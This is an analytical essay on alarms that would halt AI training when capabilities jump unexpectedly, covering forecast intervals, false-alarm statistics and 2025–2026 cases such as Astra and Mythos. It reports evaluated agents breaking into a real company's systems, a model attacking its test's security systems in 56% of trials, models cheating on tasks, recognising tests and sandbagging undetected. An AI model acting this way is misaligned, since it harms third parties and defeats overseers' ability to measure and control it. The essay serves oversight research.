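A trigger needs three numbers from the forecaster: a predicted score and the two ends of an interval around it. An 80% interval is a natural choice, with a one-in-ten chance that the score lands below it and a one-in-ten chance that it lands above. The size of a miss is then

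miss in interval widths = (measured score − predicted score) / (top of interval − bottom of interval)

If the prediction sits in the middle, any miss above 0.5 is outside the interval. Take Run C from the invented example, whose developer forecast 45 and measured 62:

| 80% interval | Width | Miss in points | Miss in interval widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 35 to 55 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
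| 25 to 65 | 40 | 17 | 0.43 |

The same 17 points are very surprising to the first developer and unremarkable to the third. A rule that halted training at one full interval width would stop only the first. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, one score in ten lands above the top of an 80% interval, so a rule that acted at half a width would halt training too often.

The hard part of forecasting is choosing an interval that reflects the real uncertainty. Developers can repeat a small run to see how much the result varies. Khatri and colleagues ran their recipe three times, and the ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way. But repeated runs measure only random variation, and a change of method can matter much more. In an earlier version of the recipe, they raised the numerical precision of the model's last layer to fix rounding errors, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That increase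 is more than twice the width of the 0.04 interval from the repeated runs.

Hillebrandt might reply that he wants developers to be careful precisely when they use new methods. That is a fair argument for testing, but if it also justified a halt, a bug fix would be as much cause for alarm as a new ability to break into servers.

A better interval would also cover disagreement between formulas that fit the data equally well and account for the developer's past forecasting errors. If 16 of a developer's last 20 forecasts were off by 12 points or less, then 12 points either side is a reasonable 80% interval for the next one, provided that the next run isn't very different. A regulator could also use past forecasts to catch a developer that sets its intervals much too wide, because far too few of its scores would fall outside them.

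### Averages and single skills

Forecasts for averages are better because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster's typical error on any one task is 20 points. If the errors on 40 tasks were unrelated, the typical error on the average would be 20/√40, or about 3 points. They are not unrelated, since a model that does unexpectedly well on one task tends to do well on others. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error on the average is

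20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/40)

With ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation of the error in the average is 7 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the 80% interval is then about 18 points wide for the average and 51 for a single task.

A trigger based on the average would be much more precise, but it would miss a large jump on a single dangerous task, which is what people are worried about. If a model beat its forecast by 80 points on a hacking task and matched it on the other 39 tasks, the average would rise by two points, a ninth of the width of the average's forecast interval. A trigger on the hacking task alone would detect the jump, which is 1.6 times the width of that task's interval. But it would ignore a 25-point miss, which falls inside the interval and could be the difference between a clumsy hacking assistant and a useful one.

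Individual dangerous skills are probably harder to forecast than this arithmetic suggests. The tests for them are small and new, so there are few past scores to fit a curve to, and many of those scores are zero. The scaling laws have been much better at predicting scores on school maths and short Python problems, which thousands of people have used to test models for years.

With Ruan and colleagues' approach, a developer could use both kinds of score by forecasting the hacking score from the model's general ability at the same checkpoint, then comparing the forecast with the actual score. A model that was better than expected at everything, hacking included, would match this forecast, and a level trigger could deal with it if it were dangerous. If a model was unusually good at hacking but ordinary at everything else, its hacking score would be well above the forecast. The developer could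 then look for a specific cause, such as a new batch of training data, before deciding whether to continue the run.

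## What happened when frontier models gained more than expected?

Since late 2025, frontier models have several times improved faster than expected, most often at hacking. In one case, the developer restricted work on a model before releasing it. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models, but it gives some idea of whether unexpected gains triggered alarms and whether those alarms were justified.

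### OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 solved 27% of the challenges OpenAI used, and in November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding jobs, solved 76%.

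These were two finished models, so the jump was between generations, not between checkpoints. OpenAI gave no forecast for the newer model alongside the scores, so we can't tell whether it beat expectations or by how much. But OpenAI expected later models to continue on the same trajectory, and it was planning as though each new one could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about), or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

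According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI linked the gains in particular to models working on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks possible. Persistence alone can raise a score a lot. A model with a 27% chance of solving a puzzle would solve it about 79% of the time with five independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so retries probably explain only part of the rise. Even a partial explanation would make the jump less mysterious, though a more persistent attacker is still a problem for network defenders.

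OpenAI did not announce a pause. It said it was training models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitoring for misuse and bringing in outside red teams, and it planned to give vetted defenders access to stronger tools. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told SC Media that it was "important to not overhype the threats". That was fair, since solving puzzles is easier than breaking into a defended company. But OpenAI's December warning was well timed, because in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

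GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already finished, so a halt over the 76% result could only have applied to the next model, and OpenAI was already preparing for that model to be dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 runs and beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

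If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need only about 96% accuracy on each one to complete the task 30% of the time, so a rise from 0% to 30% need not mean that a new ability suddenly appeared. A model with 90% accuracy per step would have a 71% chance of failing all ten runs, so some earlier models may have been much closer to succeeding than their zeros suggested. Ten runs are also too few to separate the two successful models, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 38% chance of completing the task two or fewer times.

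AISI nevertheless found what looks like a real surprise. It tracks how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks, and it concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of its trends. Those trends are a kind of forecast, made by testers who don't sell the models, so this case comes closest of those here to a forecast miss that an outsider could measure.

Broader measures of capability showed fairly ordinary progress that spring. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the ECI rose at about 15 points a year, roughly its pace since 2024. The index had sped up before then, as had two of the three other measures that Epoch AI examined, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. So a trigger based on general capability would probably not have fired in the months when AISI's cyber results departed from their trends.

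Benjamin Todd considers several explanations for the gains that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and it couldn't keep up that rate. Alternatively, AI may have been learning general skills that would make progress on agent tasks keep accelerating, or it may have made Anthropic's own researchers much faster. Todd finds the size explanation one of the two most plausible, though he doesn't rule any out.

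The difference matters for a surprise trigger because the same model could surprise the testers but not the company that built it. A developer knows before training starts that a run will be five times larger, and can include that in its forecast. AISI's trends follow progress over time, so they would still show a jump.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. AISI published GPT-5.5's results within weeks, and most of the head start Anthropic had promised defenders disappeared. A surprise trigger inside Anthropic would not have helped, because the unexpected event happened at a competitor. Alaga and Schuett's proposal that developers pause together is at least an attempt to address that problem.

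Later evidence supported the worry about Mythos itself. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Finding flaws also helps the people who fix them, so the number doesn't measure how much harm the model would have done if attackers had used it.

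### Astra, from first doubts to release

OpenAI decided to restrict work on Astra after only a few days of internal tests. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Until then it had rated its models no higher than High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compares with Astra.

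A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning in every application where the model acted as an agent, including training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

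Unlike Hillebrandt's automatic stop, this partial hold had a clear condition for ending: secure the activity, then resume it.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test.

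The expert-led tests were more convincing. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a malicious file. In a hardened operating system, it chained several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account. Contamination is a much weaker objection to these results, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

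OpenAI was judging its own model, and it ran these tests with the access it planned to give approved defenders, not the public's default settings. Even so, the evidence supported the initial alarm. Acting on "cannot rule out" on 7 August was also useful, because OpenAI had stricter controls in place for most of the 25 days it took to gather that evidence.

Confirmation did not lead to a longer stop. OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. People who think a Critical model should never be released will see this as a failure of the framework, while those who think safeguards can work will see a hold that did its job in under four weeks. By then, everyone agreed that the model was very capable, and the dispute was about what to do with it.

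The decision was based on a capability threshold, and surprise seems to have had little influence on it. OpenAI described the gains as significant but did not say what scores it had expected.

### The pause after Hugging Face

OpenAI was also holding back training for a different reason, and the two restrictions overlapped. In July, agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. The table lists the two decisions separately.

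| | After the Hugging Face incident | After Astra's test results |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Agents attacked a real company during a test | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level |
| What stopped | Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements |
| When it resumed | Smaller-scale work after two weeks; a large RL run on 28 August | Whenever an activity met the requirements |

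OpenAI held back the larger RL runs, which were for future versions of Astra, until it had set higher security standards for their training environment. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The incident surprised OpenAI more clearly than any test score described here. Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that it showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The company learned this from an attack on someone else's servers. A trigger based on surprising benchmark scores would have fired only if one of those scores had also been unexpectedly high, and OpenAI's accounts mention no such score.

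The agents' choices were also part of the problem. OpenAI later built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests. Evaluators can't foresee this behavior from a capability score, because the score counts solved tasks and not the methods a model will try when stuck.

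### Anthropic's pace doubles

The most recent alarm concerned the speed of progress across many models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic.

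Few outsiders thought the company was close. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tentatively estimated that AI was speeding up labour at Anthropic by about 1.55 times. It also estimated that even a fourfold speed-up would make overall progress only 1.75 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because later tests suggested that the model in question couldn't do research in key areas.

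In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic then let METR assess whether Anthropic's AI R&D had accelerated. For about 11 weeks, ending in late October, METR's staff examined internal benchmark scores, data on training methods and compute, staff surveys and the company's forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute.

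The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it estimated AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

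If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the gain is 0.9 of the old pace. Attributing 80% of that gain (0.72) to AI means the company would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI's help. This split is rough, and METR stresses that the 80% is uncertain.

Staff reports support the same conclusion but are hard to use. Employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Redwood's estimate is roughly right, a real twelvefold gain should much more than double the pace of progress. The employees are probably overestimating the gain, or thinking only of the tasks where the model helps most. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks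 changed several times during the investigation.

#### How solid is the doubling?

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. Adjusted for that, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The distinction matters because a jump from a larger model may not happen again, while faster research could speed up further research.

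The newest models are some evidence against Ord's reading. METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks these scores rule out a single step at Mythos with an unchanged rate otherwise, though he accepts that someone looking only at released models could see that pattern. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

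METR lists other reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. That would fit the steady rise of Epoch AI's index over the same period, because the industry's best score could keep rising at its usual pace while Anthropic caught up. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, but METR thinks it has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

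Outsiders can't fully settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part the public can see. If he is right, readers have to take METR's word for the rest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

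#### On either side of two

The August figure shows how awkward a numerical threshold can be. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful.

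Anthropic changed its position within days. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, it first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought it already had. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has met the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. According to her, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stands, along with new safety and security measures.

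Like most company policies, Anthropic's calls for safeguards rather than a stop when a model crosses the threshold. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Amodei had gone further on 12 September, during METR's investigation, when he called for the whole industry to slow down.

A checkpoint test might have missed the change entirely if its forecast was updated after every model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's index had been rising by 12 points a year, that the company finishes a model every two months, and that progress then speeds up to 1.9 times the old rate. The next model should gain 2 points but gains 3.8, and the 1.8-point difference could easily fall within the margin of error. If the company then updates its trend line to include the new model, it will expect more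 from the one after that, and it may never record a large miss. If it kept the old trend line for comparison, the index would be almost 11 points above that line after a year.

### Surprises and expected levels

Mythos Preview is the best example of a surprising score, because it broke from the trends outside testers were tracking, although Anthropic may have expected more from a much larger model. The Hugging Face attack was also a surprise, but because of the agents' behaviour rather than a score. OpenAI defined the High and Critical levels before its models reached them, and its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI had warned of High in advance but gave no date for Critical, so we can't say how much sooner than expected Astra reached it.

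Whether Anthropic's acceleration was a surprise depends on whose forecast we use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and has since said that he was seriously wrong. METR's team didn't expect it either. But McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process with METR because it anticipated further acceleration, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own. A halt triggered by surprise, if it relied on the company's own forecasts, could therefore have missed an acceleration that surprised nearly everyone else. METR saw some of those forecasts, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, so a forecast that proved wrong could have stayed private.

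| Case | Expected beforehand | What happened | Tested on | Developer's response | Later evidence | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking puzzles, 2025 | No published forecast | Score rose from 27% to 76% in three months | Two finished models | Public warning within six weeks; no pause announced | OpenAI treated a new model as High in February 2026 | Unclear; the next level arrived after a warning |
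| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI's trends; a lead of 6 to 18 months | 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack succeeded | Finished model | Promised defenders a head start | GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within weeks | Yes, for outside testers |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical level already defined; no date | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Unreleased model | Partial hold, announced the next day | OpenAI confirmed Critical after 25 days | Expected level; timing unclear |
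| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI underestimated its models | Agents broke into a real company | Agents in a test | Two-week pause, longer for large runs | Brockman admitted the underestimate | Yes, through behaviour |
| Anthropic's pace, October 2026 | Some outsiders expected 1.15 to 1.3 times the old rate | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Released and unreleased models | Promised a report and new safeguards | Anthropic says it has crossed its threshold; most evidence is redacted | Expected threshold, reached sooner than outsiders forecast |

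## How often would a jump alarm be wrong?

OpenAI's August alarm over Astra turned out to be right, but the handful of published cases isn't enough to estimate how often such alarms would be wrong. Like a medical test, a jump alarm can be wrong in two ways. It can go off when the model hasn't really changed (a false alarm), or fail to go off when the model has become dangerous (a missed alarm). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

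### False alarms from chance

If a model's true success rate on a 100-task test is 40%, its score will vary from one test to the next with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 4.9 points. A jump is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 7 points.

If a developer counts any rise of 14 points as a jump, a model that hasn't improved will show one in about 2% of comparisons. A developer who runs 10 test suites at 20 checkpoints and compares each score with the one before makes 200 comparisons, so chance alone should produce four or five false alarms. If the comparisons are independent, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Requiring a rise of 24 points cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the developer will then miss most real jumps of moderate size.

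| Rule for an alarm | Expected false alarms per run | Chance of at least one | Chance of catching a real rise from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 4.3 | 99% | 81% |
| 18 points | 0.9 | 61% | 61% |
| 24 points | 0.05 | 5% | 28% |
| 15 points, then 15 again on fresh tasks | 0.05 | 5% | 58% |

The last rule is by far the best. Whenever a score rises by 15 points, the developer tests both checkpoints again on 100 new tasks and raises the alarm only if the gap reappears. This would take about three retests per run. Using 400 tasks from the start would be even better, because a 12-point threshold would then keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per run and catch the real rise 99% of the time. But tests for dangerous skills rarely have that many tasks.

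These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but scores on different test suites tend to move together. A model that improves at coding, for example, usually improves at hacking too. If all ten suites rose and fell together, the 200 comparisons would behave like 20. The chance of at least one false alarm at the 14-point bar would fall to about 36%, but any false alarm would appear in all ten suites at once and look very convincing.

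Tasks also overlap. METR (2026) explains that its time-horizon suite has about 230 tasks in only about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. If the 100 tasks came in families of three, and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, they would give only about as much information as 50 independent tasks. The standard error of a difference would rise to about 10 points, and the 14-point bar would produce around 15 false alarms per run.

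Giving both checkpoints the same tasks reduces the noise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and fails every time on another third. On a test like that, only the remaining third adds noise when an unchanged model is retested, so the standard error of the difference is nearer 4 points than 7. Developers should probably measure the noise by running one checkpoint several times, because the textbook formula could overestimate or underestimate it.

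Companies don't always adjust for the number of comparisons they make. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 would break OpenAI's content rules in several categories, using a significance level of 0.1 with no correction. Up to one category in ten could look different by chance. This is fine for deciding what to look at more closely, but a rule that stops training needs a much stricter standard.

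### Setting the boundaries in advance

A developer who sees a suspicious score will want to run more tasks, but may keep checking the total and stop as soon as it looks high enough. Checking five times this way nearly triples the error rate of a test designed for 5%. Sequential testing avoids this by fixing the stopping points before the first task.

Suppose the developer expects a 40% success rate and would worry about 60%. The test could work like this:

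1. Start a count at zero. Add one for each task the model solves and subtract one for each failure.
2. If the count reaches −6, stop and conclude that nothing has changed.
3. If it reaches +20, stop and raise the alarm.

A model that succeeds 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to pass a given trial as one that succeeds 40% of the time, and two-thirds as likely to fail it. If successes outnumber failures by 20, the results are therefore 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely under the stronger model as under the weaker one. The alarm threshold is this high because the developer will run the test 200 times, and it keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at about 5%.

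The test finishes quickly when there has been no jump. If a model solves 40% of tasks, its score takes about 30 tasks on average to reach −6. A model that solves 60% sets off the alarm 91% of the time, and its test takes about 89 tasks on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 140 tasks every time.

However, this arithmetic assumes that the developer knows the 40% precisely, which would take many more tasks at the earlier checkpoint. Some tests would also run well past 100 tasks, so the developer would need a large stock of them. The boundaries protect only against errors due to chance, so if the test itself has changed, running more tasks will make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

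### False alarms from a changed measurement

METR's time horizons show how much an estimate can change while the model stays the same. METR estimates them by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on short and long tasks. Until March 2026, a mistake in the fitting method made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less, so progress had looked a bit faster than it was.

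After the correction, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

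METR's own checks support this. Leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The task lengths are also very noisy. METR (2026) reported in January that skilled people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other lengths were estimates.

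The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain because the time horizon depends on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a method the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
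|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but the same reasoning would be a problem for a surprise trigger. If testers use the trend to dismiss a result that departs from it, the trigger will never fire on a doubtful measurement, even when the model really has jumped.

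Changing the scaffold can have just as large an effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard one, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in one that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. In the second scaffold, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

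The press reported a rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. On that scaffold Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was 55 points, and the other 37 points came from the change of scaffold. The reported jump was partly false, but the remaining rise was still very large. Dismissing the whole result because of the scaffold would have been a worse mistake for a developer than taking it at face value.

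OpenAI had already seen this effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. If a developer had switched on those settings between two checkpoints, the 25-point rise would have passed even the 24-point bar.

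Leaked questions can also produce a false jump. Suppose the answers to 20 of the 100 tasks get into the training data. A model that still solves 40% of the others will score 52%. Leakage was the worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where OpenAI reported 78.5% for Sol.

A suspicious pattern doesn't prove a leak. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several tasks that METR's suite shares with a public benchmark, scoring 100% on one where its predecessor scored 0%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at that type of task.

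Some errors are simple mistakes in running a test. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company had published the card 19 days earlier. This error did little harm, but a similar one in a hacking test could stop a training run.

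The developer can easily fix most of these problems by rerunning the previous checkpoint whenever the scaffold, settings or scoring changes, then comparing both checkpoints' scores under the new conditions. This won't reveal a leak, since the new checkpoint may have seen answers that the old one hadn't, so the developer also needs questions that have never been online. Testing both checkpoints with the same old scaffold is useful for spotting a jump, but a test for danger should use the best scaffold available, because an attacker would.

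### Missed alarms

The ARC-AGI-3 result is also a good example of weak elicitation. Before OpenAI changed the settings, Sol's score made it look bad at learning new games. A raw pretraining checkpoint can look even weaker in an agent test. Testers may therefore miss an ability long after the model acquires it, then see an apparent jump when they start testing properly.

Saturated benchmarks miss improvements for the opposite reason, that the model already does too well for the test to measure further gains. Lee notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and that around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a higher score is practically impossible without cheating. HealthBench is a more recent example. GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, after OpenAI adjusted for the length of the answers. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test of clinicians'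 tasks, they scored 46.2 and 60.5. A trigger based only on the older test would have missed that 14-point gain.

Time horizons have no maximum score, so saturation affects them differently. Once a model can do the hardest tasks, nothing in the suite sets an upper limit on the estimate, and the interval becomes extremely wide. METR says its present tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

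Some models can also tell that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model will rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families tested. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during a real evaluation.

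Test awareness can change during training, which makes checkpoints harder to compare. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. In January 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, the checkpoints mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment.

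Measured test awareness doesn't rise with every new model. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about how the task would be graded in 48%. Forkast reports that Apollo later found alignment-test awareness in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a fall might mean that the model notices tests less, or that it notices them without mentioning it. OpenAI has found that by the end of one RL stage, a model's reasoning about tests could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

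It isn't clear how much this awareness affects behaviour, though some evidence suggests it has less effect than one might expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. Most of this research is about whether models behave well, whereas a jump alarm depends on whether they do their best. A model that knows it is taking a hacking test may still try to solve it.

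The worst case for an alarm is a model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Nobody knows how often this happens, but people aren't good at detecting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked auditors to pick out models trained to underperform. The auditors judged only one of five models correctly at first, wrongly accusing all three honest ones, and two of five after they were allowed to train the models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could underperform undetected in tests where OpenAI instructed it to, though OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

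### How much to believe an alarm

If dangerous checkpoints are rare, even a fairly good alarm will be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose that 1% of checkpoints have crossed a dangerous level, and that the alarm catches 80% of those but also goes off for 5% of safe checkpoints. An 18-point bar with ten independent test suites gives about that 5% rate. These numbers are invented, and 80% could easily be too high, given the missed alarms described above.

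Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 would be dangerous and 80 of them would set off the alarm. But 495 of the 9,900 safe ones would set it off too. Only 80 of the 575 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 14%. In general, this is Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous | alarm) = (s × d) / (s × d + f × (1 − d))

Here d is the share of dangerous checkpoints, s is the chance that the alarm detects one, and f is the false-alarm rate. Repeating the test helps a great deal if its errors are independent.

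| Result | Dangerous checkpoints left, out of 100 | Safe checkpoints left, out of 9,900 | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two alarms in a row | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Three in a row | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| One alarm, then none on the retest | 16 | 470 | 3% |

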